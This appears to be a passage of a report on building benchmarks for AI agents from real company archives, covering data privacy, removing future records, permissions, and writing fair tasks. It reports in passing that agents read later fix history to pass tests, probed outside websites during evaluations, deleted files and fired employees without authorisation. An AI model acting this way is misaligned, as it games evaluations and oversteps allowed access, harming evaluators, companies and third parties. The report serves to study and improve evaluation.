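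Critics also doubt that anonymisation works. *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data* (Smalley, 2026) describes a letter in which 121 members of Congress argued that removing names and email addresses doesn't necessarily make data anonymous. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which supported the flight attendants in court, made much the same point in a WIRED passage quoted in EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*. Bobby Samuels runs Protege, a company that vets and sells such data, so he has little reason to exaggerate the danger, but he has also warned that personal details could leak into a model's output if the data is poorly anonymised.

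The flight attendants' union won concessions from Google. The company accepted the exclusion of health, disciplinary and other records, promised not to re-identify anyone, and agreed to a review by an independent assessor chosen in collaboration with the union. The union then withdrew its objection (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, still expects trouble whenever someone copies, licenses or steals such a dataset. The agreed terms are considerably stricter than the original contract, but Spirit's employees got them through a union, a court case and pressure from Congress, none of which the staff of a closed ten-person startup are likely to have.

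Customers have a different complaint, because they may have shared contracts, invoices or product plans with a company in confidence. Replacing their names doesn't make those plans any less secret. Spirit's pilots' union similarly wanted some safety records kept confidential even after cleaning. The attorney Greg Ewing has called this kind of data "legally radioactive".

US bankruptcy law protects customers' personal information more than employees'. A court-appointed ombudsman examined the Spirit sale on behalf of consumers and found that the airline and Google had taken "consequential steps" to protect them, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*. The Bankruptcy Code's definition of personally identifiable information covers only details that people give a company to obtain a product or service for personal use, so it includes a passenger's booking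 but not a flight attendant's timecards. In Law360's *Data Sale In Spirit Bankruptcy Raises Novel Privacy Risks*, attorneys at the law firm Patterson Belknap point to gaps in how the code protects employee information.

The rules are stricter in the European Union, where a company needs a legal basis for using personal data and a buyer doesn't acquire one just by paying for the records. In September 2025, however, the EU's highest court ruled in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board that data with the names replaced isn't automatically personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying the people. A buyer who relies on that ruling needs the data cleaned well enough to withstand a serious attempt to identify people.

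Using an archive only for testing avoids some of these problems, since the model doesn't learn from the records, but it doesn't keep the records private. When an evaluator tests a commercial model, the harness sends the files the agent opens to the model's developer or a cloud company. The evaluator therefore needs a contract that forbids those companies from storing the records or training on them, as well as permission from whoever supplied the archive.

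Washington state lawmakers are considering a Worker Data Privacy Act that would prohibit selling workplace records for AI training, even after the records are de-identified, according to *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026).

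## Rebuilding a company so that an agent can work in it

A cleaned archive is still only a set of exported files. Before an agent can do a job in it, evaluators have to choose a date for the job, remove all later records, work out which records a given employee could open, and supply programs for reading and changing them. A mistake at any of these steps can reveal the answer or make the task impossible, and in the final score either problem will look like a strength or weakness of the model.

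Suppose that on 4 March a support manager at a software company asks an engineer why some customers were charged twice. The engineer finds the cause on 6 March and fixes it on 9 March. The company closes the following year and sells its records. In the exported records, the ticket about the double charges is marked "Resolved", and its last comment explains the cause. An agent with access to all the records could answer the manager's question by reading that comment.

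### Choosing a version and a date

The version is the exact set of files and software in the test. The date is the moment in the company's history when the agent starts work. If evaluators find a customer's real name in an old email and replace it, they create a new version with the same date. Scores from the two versions may not be comparable, so the evaluators need to record which version each agent used.

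Hua and Lian generate their drug company's files from structured data, so the same version always produces the same files. They also keep a checksum for each file, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone changes the file.

Email is fairly easy to restore to an earlier date, because people can't normally edit a message after sending it. Tickets are harder because, as *Mining Issue Trackers* (2024) explains, anything in a ticket can change after someone creates it, including the description and the person responsible. Jira records the old value and new value for each change, along with when it was made and who made it, so evaluators can start with the final ticket and undo every change made after 4 March.

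That works only if the export includes the history. If a customer database stores only the current address and payment plan, the evaluators can't undo later changes to them. They then have to find an old backup, avoid tasks that depend on those details, or accept that the agent will see a few facts from after the date of the task.

Inventing a company avoids this problem. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) simulated six months at a made-up company and stored each fact with the dates between which it was true. The software can produce any employee's mail, chat, calendar and files for any day in that period.

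### Hiding what happened next

The best evidence on what happens when later records stay in a test comes from programming. SWE-Bench-Pro gives agents bugs from real software projects, with the code set back to before they were fixed. But the public copies still contained the projects' later history, including the fixes, and agents could read it with ordinary commands. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compares scores on those copies with scores on otherwise identical copies without that history.

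| Model | Solved with later history present | Solved with later history removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 43.39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% |

Most of the other models changed by about a point or less, because they rarely looked at the history. The leak thus distorted comparisons between models as well as individual scores. Qwen3-Coder Next appeared level with Opus 4.6, but was seven points behind once neither could read the fixes. Instructions also affected scores. Qwen3.6 27B solved 66.81% of the tasks when told to inspect the history before editing any file, compared with 49.68% when the later history was gone.

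A careful engineer would read the history, so an agent that reads it isn't necessarily cheating. Evaluators can't rely on telling agents not to look at the later records, so they have to remove them.

Small clues can also give the answer away. In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a test of finding faults in large software systems, the names of the work folders contained the original ticket numbers, and some agents searched for the later fixes. After the researchers renamed the folders and removed the later code, their leak detector flagged 1.1% of GPT-5.4's attempts, down from 28.3%. A company archive has many similar clues, such as a file called "double charge, final explanation" or a calendar entry for a meeting to discuss the fix.

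The test environment itself can also leak answers. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, reports 60 practice environments that returned some form of the reference answer to the model, often through feedback or error messages. Some stored the hidden tests where the agent could find them. The researchers now copy those tests in only when the agent submits its work, and delete them afterwards.

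Search engines can also reveal later events. *FutureSim* (2026), a forecasting test, first tried to limit web searches to pages from before a certain date. Later information still got through, because publishers had updated old articles and search rankings reflected later events. *FutureSim* switched to a stored collection of dated articles and chose a search model that had finished training before the period in question, so that it couldn't favour articles that later turned out to be important. A company's internal search could have the same fault. If it ranks documents by how often people open them, a dull memo from February might come top because everyone read it after the double charges.

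Evaluators can't remove what a model learned in training. A model trained on recent news would have learned that Spirit Airlines stopped flying in May 2026, even if its task were set in March. This matters less for a small startup that never made the news.

*Frontier Autolab* (2026) describes a subtler leak, which it calls "briefing-selection leakage". Every document in a briefing predates the decision, but the person who chose the documents knew the outcome. In the double-charge example, an evaluator who knows that an expired discount code caused the fault might give the agent ten files, three of them about discount codes. All ten are accurately dated, but the selection points the agent to the answer, whereas the engineer had to find those three files among thousands.

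### Permissions and tools

The agent needs access to everything one employee could see on 4 March, whether or not it concerns the task. Giving it everything the company had on that date would be wrong, because no engineer could read the payroll records or the board's email.

Archives often make it hard to work out what the engineer could access on 4 March. A chat export may list a channel's members only as of the export date, and the engineer might have changed teams since. A mistake could let the agent read a manager's private summary of the problem or deny it a file that the engineer used. Chen and colleagues could tie access to each employee's job history because they had invented the jobs. With a real archive, evaluators have to piece that history together from staff lists, messages about people joining channels, and records of who opened what.

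The same permissions must apply in every program. Hiding a document in the shared drive achieves little if its text still appears in search results. Hua and Lian's agent uses one employee identity for both the files and the company's record systems, so it can't get around a restriction by using a different program.

An export contains a company's Slack messages, but not a running copy of Slack. Evaluators have to supply the programs, usually simplified imitations that accept direct commands from the agent. *BARC-Bench* (2026), a safety test, does this for several invented organisations. One is a recruiting business with 555 documents and other items spread over six tool servers, which are programs that let an agent use a service. The benchmark's builders had to make sure that the contract mentioned in an email matched the one in the document store. Records in a real archive usually agree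 already, unless cleaning has broken the links between them, so most of the work is building the imitation software.

An imitation of a company's systems can make an agent fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. The search tool might ignore a filter that works in the real product, or a document might link to a website that no longer exists. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* identifies similar problems in the well-known benchmark SWE-bench Verified, another set of programming tasks. Faults in the setup make some tasks fail even when the agent's fix is correct, and others fail when an outside web address doesn't respond.

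### Recording changes and resetting

Once an agent can send messages and edit records, evaluators need to know exactly what it changed. Chen and colleagues compare the workspace before and after each task. An email counts only if it reached the recipients' mailboxes. In tasks that involve business systems, every named record must end in the right state, and the agent must not have changed any unrelated record. Hua and Lian allow only the changes that the employee's role permits and log them in order, so they can replay the log to check the final state.

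The next run has to start from the original records, or an agent might find the previous agent's finished report in a shared folder. To test their rebuilding process, Hua and Lian built their company three times and confirmed that all the files matched. Their checks also caught all four errors they then planted: a changed file, a personal file that the employee shouldn't see, a renamed file from the grader's side, and a missing piece of evidence.

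Evaluators must also decide how often to reset the workspace. Chen and colleagues let an agent work through all of one employee's tasks for a day in the same workspace, which is closer to real work. In some runs, however, up to seven of their 49 business-system tasks could not be graded because an earlier task had changed the records they depended on. Resetting before every task would have prevented this. But if an agent deleted a customer's record, the reset would restore it before the next task, and evaluators would miss most of the damage.

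Two copies of a company with identical files can still give an agent different working conditions. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports that removing the time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench-2, a test of command-line work, raised scores by about five to ten points. Running several tasks on one machine also slowed their downloads, which left agents less time to work. An agent could therefore do worse on a copy of a company just because the machine was busy.

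### PharmaCo: the full view against hand-picked files

Rebuilding a company is worthwhile only if it gives different results from a folder of relevant files, which takes much less work to prepare. Hua and Lian tested this directly with WorkWorlds, their system for building companies before anyone writes the tasks. They rebuilt their main company, PharmaCo, from a drug company's donated files on regulation, manufacturing, quality, suppliers and the stability of products over time.

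Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, turned real events at the company into eight tasks. Each expert wrote a version of every task, and the two then agreed on one set. The tasks include assessing a product's shelf life, auditing a change at a supplier and replying to an authority. They cover six employee positions and have 72 scoring criteria in total.

Each expert also picked the files that an agent would need for each task, as the makers of many benchmarks do. They couldn't edit the files or add new ones. They typically chose nine, while employees in manufacturing science and quality control could see 775. The agents were Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For each task, each agent had four runs with the full view and two with each expert's selection:

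8 tasks × 3 agents × (4 + 2 + 2) runs = 192 runs.

Nothing else differed between the two conditions. The researchers also checked which files each agent had read. They counted an agent as having accessed the evidence for a criterion only if it had opened every document in at least one sufficient set, so seeing a file's name in a list wasn't enough.

| Measure | Full view | Experts' files | Difference, with 95% interval |
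|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence access | 72.8% | 90.4% | 17.6 points (10.3 to 24.3) |
| Criterion pass rate | 68.0% | 76.7% | 8.7 points (1.0 to 15.6) |
| Pass rate once the agent had the evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% | −1.5 points (no interval given) |
| Files and records read per run | 28.6 | 15.2 | −13.4 (no interval given) |

The agents did worse with the full view, and the main reason seems to be that they didn't find the right files. Once they had the evidence, they did about equally well in both conditions. Hua and Lian estimated how the agents would have done with the full view if they had found the evidence as often as they did in the experts' files. With the full view, agents passed 84.2% of criteria when they had the evidence and about 23.2% when they didn't, so the estimate is

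0.904 × 84.2% + 0.096 × 23.2% ≈ 78.4%.

This is slightly above the 76.9% they scored with the experts' files, before statistical adjustment. By this calculation, the difference in finding evidence accounts for the whole gap.

The calculation assumes that the evidence agents missed would have been as useful to them as the evidence they found. But criteria with hard-to-find evidence may also be harder to meet, in which case the 84.2% comes from an easier mix of criteria than the 82.7%. The result is good evidence that search is a large part of the problem, but weaker evidence that hundreds of irrelevant files do no other harm.

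The effect varied a lot between tasks. In the supplier audit, the pass rate rose from 59.4% with the full view to 86.5% with the experts' files. In a task called validation defence, it fell from 78.7% to 65.7%, even though agents found the listed evidence equally often in both conditions. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts left out related records the agents needed to understand the evidence.

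The choice of files also affected comparisons between agents. Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points with the full view, but by only 7.7 with the experts' files. The researchers think much of Opus 5's lead comes from being better at finding evidence, a useful skill at work that a prepared folder hardly tests. But finding evidence isn't enough. The experts' selections increased GPT-5.6 Sol's access to evidence by 22.3 points, the most of any agent, but its pass rate rose by only 6.9.

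Switching from one expert's files to the other's changed a task's pass rate by 6.6 points on average, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 9.2. Hua and Lian attribute this to the experts' different choices, but some of it must be chance. The experts picked exactly the same files for three of the eight tasks, including the shelf-life task, which had the largest gap, 13.3 points. Different choices can't have caused that gap, which amounts to 24 passes out of 30 against 20, given five criteria and six runs for each expert's selection. An interval above zero doesn't show that the choice of files mattered, because the average size of the gaps would be above zero even if they were entirely random.

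On the other hand, the researchers had already corrected one serious difference. For the reply to the authority, the second expert originally left out a document that all 14 criteria depended on, and added it after a check before the runs caught the omission. Many benchmarks might not have such a check, so the choice of expert could matter more in them than it did here. The 6.6 points are a rough sign that selections can matter, but they don't reliably measure how much.

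The study has other limits. It covers only eight tasks at one company, and the interval for the main result runs from a gain of one point to almost 16. Depending on which single task is left out, the estimate ranges from 6.4 to 11.8 points. The experts picked only about 1% of the files, so nobody knows whether a folder of 50 or 100 files would give results closer to the full view. GPT-5.6 Sol graded most of the work and was also one of the agents, although this should have little effect on comparisons of the same agent in two conditions.

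PharmaCo was also more static than a real company. No colleague changed a file during a run, and all eight tasks used the same version and date. The researchers checked that dates controlled access in a separate fictional company, where a quality employee could see an approval only after it took effect. They also rebuilt three more organisations from public documents to test the construction method, but did not use them to test whether agents again did worse with the full view.

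Cost explains much of this. The study took about 110 hours of experts' time and cost roughly $18,000, excluding pilot tests and corrections. Hua and Lian have released the design and a sample company so others can repeat the comparison elsewhere, but PharmaCo remains private.

### EnterpriseClawBench: starting from employees' requests

Evaluators can also start with requests that employees have already made to an agent. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses records from an AI startup with more than 100 employees. From March to May 2026, its staff sent requests to an agent through the company's chat program, attached files and got finished documents back. The researchers' software divided these conversations into 5,291 possible tasks and kept 852.

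| Filter | What it removes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Messages of fewer than ten characters | A message containing only "?" |
| Attachments | Requests whose files are missing | An assessment based on a recording whose transcript is lost |
| Blanked-out links | Requests whose links can't be restored with confidence | The software keeps a request if the same conversation contains one clear match |
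| Web access | Requests that need a page that no longer loads | An analysis of a competitor based on an online article |
| Clear purpose | Requests that can't stand alone | An instruction to "automatically deliver" something, which the original agent didn't understand |
| Trial run | Tasks that fail when the software tests uploading, running, downloading and scoring | None published |

Most of these filters are necessary. If the transcript of a recording is lost, an agent's failure to assess the recording is not evidence about the agent's ability. The filter for a clear purpose is more questionable. When an employee sends a vague request, a good assistant asks what they mean, as the startup's agent did. Removing these requests makes the remaining tasks easier to score but leaves out a common part of office work.

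The software then rewrites the remaining requests. In one case, an employee wanted a daily project report and sent the material over several messages, mixed with timestamps, account codes and quoted chat. The rewritten task lists the meeting transcript, the notes, the colleagues' progress reports and, as a template, the previous day's report. The agent in the test no longer has to sort out that material, which was arguably part of the job.

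EnterpriseClawBench also leaves out most of the company. Each task starts in a fresh workspace with the files the employee had attached, whereas the real agent worked in a workspace that kept its files. The attached files resemble the hand-picked folders at PharmaCo, except that employees chose them before anyone planned a test. The requests are very realistic, but the test doesn't show whether an agent could have found the files itself.

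Zhong and colleagues tested 32 combinations of model and harness on 120 tasks that people had checked. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, scored 0.663 out of 1. Models did relatively badly on marketing and finance, where tasks often depended on the company's own conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models tested, graded the work. Its grades matched people's grades much more closely on text than on visual material.

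The choice of harness made a large difference for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.62 and 0.64 in the Claude Code, DeepAgents and OpenClaw harnesses, but only 0.458 in Hermes. Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 also did worse in Hermes. Claude models tend to explore the workspace, run scripts and repair their mistakes as they go. Based on records of the runs, they probably did worse in Hermes because it more often held up these actions for approval, passed the blocked work to subtasks, or cut off long output before the model had saved its document. Some runs therefore ended without a usable file.

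In an office, somebody might have approved the actions and let the work continue. The low score is a reason to be cautious about leaving a Claude model to work alone in Hermes, but it may overstate the problem for a company whose staff watch their agents.

The choice of tasks also affected the scores. In DeepAgents, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.749 on the full set of 852 tasks, more than 0.1 higher than on the 120 checked tasks. GPT-5.5 still came first of the four models tested on both sets, so the ranking was more stable than the scores. All the tasks come from one startup, and the researchers haven't released them because they contain internal material.

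### Frozen copies and live accounts

PharmaCo and EnterpriseClawBench are frozen copies that change only when the agent changes them. Testers can instead give an agent an account in systems that people are using, as Epoch AI did when it gave models Google accounts.

| Question | Frozen copy | Live account |
|---|---|---|
| Can evaluators repeat a run exactly? | Yes, if they restore the files and software | No, because records and colleagues' replies change |
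| Do colleagues answer questions? | Only if a model or a script plays them | Yes, if they have time |
| Can the agent see later events? | Only if the evaluators failed to remove them | There are none yet if the task is new, but an old task may already have its answer on file |
| What does a mistake cost? | The evaluators reset the copy | A customer may get the wrong email or refund |

Frozen copies are good for comparing models because every model gets the same copy. Live accounts are better for testing whether an agent can cope with late replies, changed passwords and colleagues who edit the same spreadsheet. A company deciding whether to use an agent could reasonably try it on a copy first and then give it a live account with limited permissions.

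Replaying an archive day by day would give some of both, but it suits news better than office messages, which depend on what the agent does. FutureSim replays news, adding each day's articles when the agent moves to the next date. With office messages, if the real engineer asked a colleague about discount codes on 5 March, the archive contains the colleague's answer. An agent that asked someone else, or asked nothing, would get a reply to a question it had never sent. After a few days the recorded messages would make little sense, and evaluators would need a model to write new ones, which would make the company partly invented again.

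Many office jobs need internet access, but it also lets an agent reach systems outside the test, including ones that belong to other people. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents from another firm's evaluation probed Epoch's site, though they didn't access any private data. Agents can target real systems even when the test company is invented. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* recounts a security test in which the fictional company's name matched a real web domain, and in a few runs models tried to get into that domain.

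Evaluators can reduce the risk by saving the web pages that a task needs and blocking everything else. If an agent must go online, they can allow specific sites and actions, as Avalon-M1 does with rules that tighten before the agent's first command. The stricter the rules, the more often an agent will fail because it can't open a page that any employee could read.

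## Writing a task as a job assignment

An agent working in a rebuilt company needs tasks. Real archives contain many possible assignments, and CompanyBench takes its tasks from work that the firm's employees had done. Copying the original message isn't enough to turn old work into a test, because the message may leave out what the recipient already knew. A manager can write "can you sort out the sales page?" to a colleague who knows which page she means, who checks it and how much time it deserves, but an agent has to get that information some other way.

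*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) asks evaluators to report four things about any test of office work: the kind of work it represents, the conditions the agent works under, the product that the next person needs, and the part of that product the score covers. This is a good minimum for describing a finished test, but writing one takes more detail.

### What an assignment must settle

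The agent's role changes what counts as good work. In an example from Hua and colleagues, an official who decides on a grant writes a different assessment from an assistant who drafts one for her. The assistant might reasonably leave the final recommendation open. The request should be in the words a colleague would use, since working out what people mean is part of most office jobs.

Background is what a new employee would learn in the first week, such as what the company sells, who does what and where the files are. Epoch AI gave its models roughly this much background. It's safest to write it once for each role and reuse it, because an evaluator who writes a new version for every task may slip in hints about the answer.

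The agent also needs to know which programs it can use and what it may do in them. No APEX-Agents task calls for deleting a file, yet Vidgen and colleagues found that agents deleted files in 36 of 30,720 runs. Such deletions are rare, but in a real office, deleting one contract could cost more than the agent had saved.

The deliverable needs a format and a destination. Hua and colleagues point out that a reviewer can't verify a correct figure if nobody recorded where it came from, so the assignment may have to ask for sources or a log of changes. House standards cover matters such as who approves expenses and how the company rounds sales figures. Surge AI built its HANDBOOK.md test around such rules. Each of the 65 tasks comes with a long policy document, and no leading model scored above 25% when the test came out in June 2026. Surge AI reports that agents fired employees without authorisation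 and sent expired medical records to insurers.

Evaluators have to decide who can answer the agent's questions and how busy those people are. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 incomplete requests and changed only a note about the user. When the note described someone sitting beside the agent and waiting to help, the model asked 266 questions over 300 runs and scored an average of 25.6 points higher than when it had nobody to ask. When the note described a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points.

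Limits on time and cost should resemble those an employer would set. JobBench stops agents after 60 minutes, and APEX-Agents stops them after 250 steps. Vidgen and colleagues examined longer runs and found most of the agents stuck in a loop, so the 250-step limit probably does little harm.

A model's score can vary widely with the number of attempts it gets and how many of them must succeed. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of the APEX-Agents tasks on a single attempt. With eight attempts at each task, it passed 11.0% if all eight had to succeed and 40.0% if only one did, though the 40.0% is relevant only to an employer willing to check eight versions of each piece of work.

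Finally, the agent needs to know when to stop or refer a decision to someone else. Sometimes it should leave the records alone. Surge AI's newest test, on accounting, covers skills including "knowing when not to make a change."

### From a chat message to a specification

The following example is invented. Pellwick sells booking software to dental clinics. Its archive includes a message that Gwen, the head of sales, sent to the company's web editor on Tuesday 12 May:

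> hey can you get the customers bit of the sales page updated before thursday's webinar? it's ancient. rob's done a new version

The page has the line "Trusted by 900 clinics". In the design file, Rob has changed this to "1,500+ clinics" and added a logo and a quote from a customer called Quillmere Dental. But according to the customer records, Quillmere cancelled on 30 April. The records also list 1,460 active accounts, of which 142 are free trials:

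paying clinics = 1,460 − 142 = 1,318.

The archive also shows that the web editor published Rob's design unchanged and that Quillmere complained on 15 May. An evaluator who used the published page as the answer key would reward agents for repeating the mistake. Old work is useful evidence of what a company needed, but someone still has to check its quality.

Here is a weak version of the task:

> Update the customer section of the sales page to match Rob's design. Count the paying clinics in the customer records, leave out free trials, and round down to the nearest hundred. Remove any company that has cancelled.

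An agent could follow these instructions perfectly without noticing anything was wrong. The evaluator has already found and settled both conflicts, so the agent only has to do some counting and page editing.

The realistic version keeps Gwen's message word for word and spreads the rest of the specification across the places where an employee would find it.

| Part | What the evaluators fix | Where the agent finds it |
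|---|---|---|
| Role | Web editor in the marketing team | Opening instructions |
| Request | Gwen's message | Chat |
| Background | Pellwick's products, staff and folders | Guide for new employees |
| Tools and permissions | Can read customer records, and can edit and publish web pages | Opening instructions |
| Deliverable | A draft page, with a link and a short note to Gwen | Web guide |
| House standards | Count only paying clinics, round down to the nearest hundred, name only current customers | Web guide |
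| People | Gwen replies within an hour, and Rob is on leave | Chat and calendar |
| Limits | Finish by Wednesday evening and spend no more than $20 | Opening instructions |
| Attempts | One submission with no feedback, although evaluators repeat the whole task five times | Opening instructions, which leave out the repeats |
| When to stop | Get Gwen's approval before publishing a page that names customers | Web guide |

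The agent starts with everything the web editor could see on 12 May. The evaluators remove the published page and the complaint, and keep some material for the grader and for the software that plays Gwen:

- The draft should have "1,300+ clinics" or equivalent wording. The evidence is in the customer records and the web guide.
- Quillmere's logo and quote should not appear, and Gwen should learn why.
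- The agent may leave a gap where the quote was, use another approved quote, or ask Gwen for one.
- If the agent asks about Quillmere, Gwen replies that she forgot they had left and wants them off the page. If it asks how to count customers, she points it to the web guide.
- Publishing without approval is a serious error. So is changing Quillmere's customer record to agree with the design.

An agent should pass if it asks Gwen about Quillmere, or if it removes the quote and explains why in its note. An agent that removes the quote without mentioning it has produced the right page, but Gwen may still praise Quillmere in Thursday's webinar.

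### How much to tell the agent

Gwen's message works as a test because the details it leaves out are recorded elsewhere. If Pellwick had no web guide, one good editor might write "1,300+ clinics" and another, counting the trials, "over 1,400 practices use Pellwick". A grader that accepted only one would be testing whether the agent could guess the evaluator's preference. Putting every detail in the request would also make the grading fair, but the agent would no longer have to find those details itself, which is part of the job.

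Pu and colleagues sort missing details into four kinds, all of which could affect the sales page. The agent might not know the goal (what to produce), a constraint (which rules to follow), an input (which records to use), or the context (what people at the company mean by a phrase like "the customers bit"). The researchers removed details from tasks in TheAgentCompany and two other benchmarks, then ran agents several times on each shortened request. Some removals made every attempt fail, some gave mixed results, and some made no difference because the agents worked out what was missing.

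Pu and colleagues also threw out cases where the removal had created a different task. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that lists every user has fulfilled the request, so the evaluator would be wrong to fail it.

The remaining removals had a large effect. On MCP-Atlas, a test of using software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved all the original tasks within three attempts. It solved 47% of the shortened ones, and 78% when it could ask a simulated user questions. Mentioning a detail vaguely could be worse than leaving it out, because an agent that read "the file" often picked one confidently, but sometimes asked when the request mentioned no file.

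*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which presents OpenAI's test of professional work, reports a similar result. GPT-5 did worse when the requests were cut to 42% of their original length on average, because it struggled to work out the context. The cuts also removed formatting instructions, so some of the drop may come from graders who preferred a layout that the requests no longer specified.

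In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether agents know when to ask. They took programming and database tasks that good models could do and put three to five gaps or contradictions in each. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, but 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. Its success rate on the programming tasks fell from 69.1% to 9.4%.

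Agents shouldn't ask about everything either, so Trinh and colleagues combine the share of questions that were relevant (precision) with the share of gaps that the agent resolved (recall):

question score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If an agent asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, and resolves four of five gaps, its precision is 8% and its recall is 80%. Its score is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%.

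This is strong evidence that those models were bad at asking for help, but it exaggerates how often an office worker has to ask. Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that nobody could fill by searching or guessing. Pellwick's web editor, by contrast, can look up the rule for counting clinics, and can make a sensible choice about Quillmere and mention it. The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench also behaves oddly, replying "irrelevant question" to anything that doesn't match a planned gap.

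Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask when the answer is worth more than the interruption. If Gwen's answer would remove all doubt, a rough version of the rule is to ask when

chance of guessing wrong × time needed to fix it > time the question takes.

If there is a 25% chance that Gwen wants a new layout for the whole page, and redoing the work would take 40 minutes, guessing wastes ten minutes on average, so a two-minute question is worth asking. If the agent is equally unsure about the size of a logo, which takes two minutes to change, guessing wastes only half a minute on average, and the agent should just choose. These estimates leave out embarrassment and angry customers, so publishing needs Gwen's approval however confident the agent is.

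The timing of the answer also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents the missing detail at fixed points in their work. The table shows how often agents on MCP-Atlas succeeded within three attempts.

| When the agent got the detail | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
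| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An early answer about the goal clearly helped. Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about inputs remain useful until about halfway, but this rests on a three-point gain over never getting an answer, which is thin evidence, especially from small samples. In separate sessions, agents could ask freely. GPT-5.2 did so in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask sooner.

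Letting agents ask questions only before they start wouldn't solve the problem. When Trinh and colleagues let Opus 4.6 read the request but not the database, it resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore. Pellwick's web editor has no reason to ask about Quillmere until she has seen both the design and the customer records. Most office tasks should probably have a natural request, with the missing details in the records or known to a colleague who can reply throughout. Evaluators can then run the same task with those details included in the request, using the same grader. The difference between the two scores estimates how much trouble the agent had working out what to do.

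### Checking that a task is fair

Having a person attempt the task is the most useful check, and it also catches faults in a cleaned archive. Vidgen and colleagues gave 96 of their 480 tasks to experts who had neither written nor reviewed them. About 10% of those tasks had a minor fault in the request, the scoring criteria or other task details. The experts took 1.37 hours on average, less than the 1.70 hours the task writers had estimated.

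Each GDPval task went through an average of five human reviews, and one reviewer had to confirm that another member of the occupation could do the work from the material provided. The experts who later graded the work still rated about 8% of tasks as underspecified. Some of those may accurately reproduce the unclear requests common in real offices, but graders shouldn't mark them against a single right answer.

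An easier check is to show the request and the records to several people in the same job and have each write down what they would hand over. If they disagree and the records don't settle it, the evaluator can accept more than one answer or add a colleague to the task who knows what was meant. Doing this before anyone writes the answer key makes it harder to dismiss a reasonable reading of the request.

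HiL-Bench adds two tests that use agents. Models must pass the task no more than 5% of the time without the missing details, and at least one model must pass close to 90% of the time with all of them. At Pellwick, an agent that couldn't see the customer records or talk to Gwen should almost never produce the right page. If agents still fail after learning about Quillmere and the paying clinics, the problem may be the website editor or the grader. The 90% requirement would be too strict for work that is difficult even with perfect instructions.

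Evaluators should also submit work they know is wrong. Hua and colleagues did this with a programming task in which an agent must copy a list of users to online storage. They wrote one script that uploaded five made-up users, one that uploaded only the first row, and one that scrambled every email address. All three passed all six of the benchmark's tests. One added check, which compared the uploaded rows with the original list, caught all three. In 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type, work with altered content could pass every test.

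A grader can also be unfair by marking an agent down for something it had no reason to do. Hua and colleagues distinguish between requirements that come from the task or the benchmark's claims and those that belong only to the wider job. Their GDPval example calls for a tool to assess the risk of giving applicants federal grants. The tool must work for every type of applicant, but the public scoring criteria don't check this, which is a gap in the test. A real grants office would also need formal approval and an audit trail. The task never mentions them, so an agent shouldn't lose marks for leaving them out, but its score is also no evidence that it could handle them.

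### Four ways of choosing and writing tasks

GDPval, APEX-Agents, JobBench and DAYJOB: Tax all draw on the experience of people who do the work being tested, but they cover that work for different reasons.

| Benchmark | How its makers chose the work | What the agent gets | Top score listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Occupations with the largest total pay in major sectors of the US economy | A detailed request with about two files on average | 79.9% |
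| APEX-Agents | Common work of investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers | A request inside a project with about 166 files | 82.4% |
| JobBench | Duties that workers want to delegate | A request with about four files, some of which conflict | 45.9% |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Eight areas of tax practice | An incomplete client request, typically with about 30 files | 10.8% |

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output, then the mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in those sectors. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, and 220 of the tasks are public. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. The requests include the full context, which Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge takes effort to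 find in real life. The 79.9% comes from Mercor's *The GDPval leaderboard*, which covers the public tasks.

APEX-Agents leaves more of the searching to the agent. Its 480 tasks share 33 projects, called "worlds", so the agent has to find a few relevant files among many. While building a world, the experts played partners, junior staff and a customer, and sent each other messages. The agent gets those messages but can't write to any of the people. Mercor ranks Gemini 4 Argon first on APEX-Agents.

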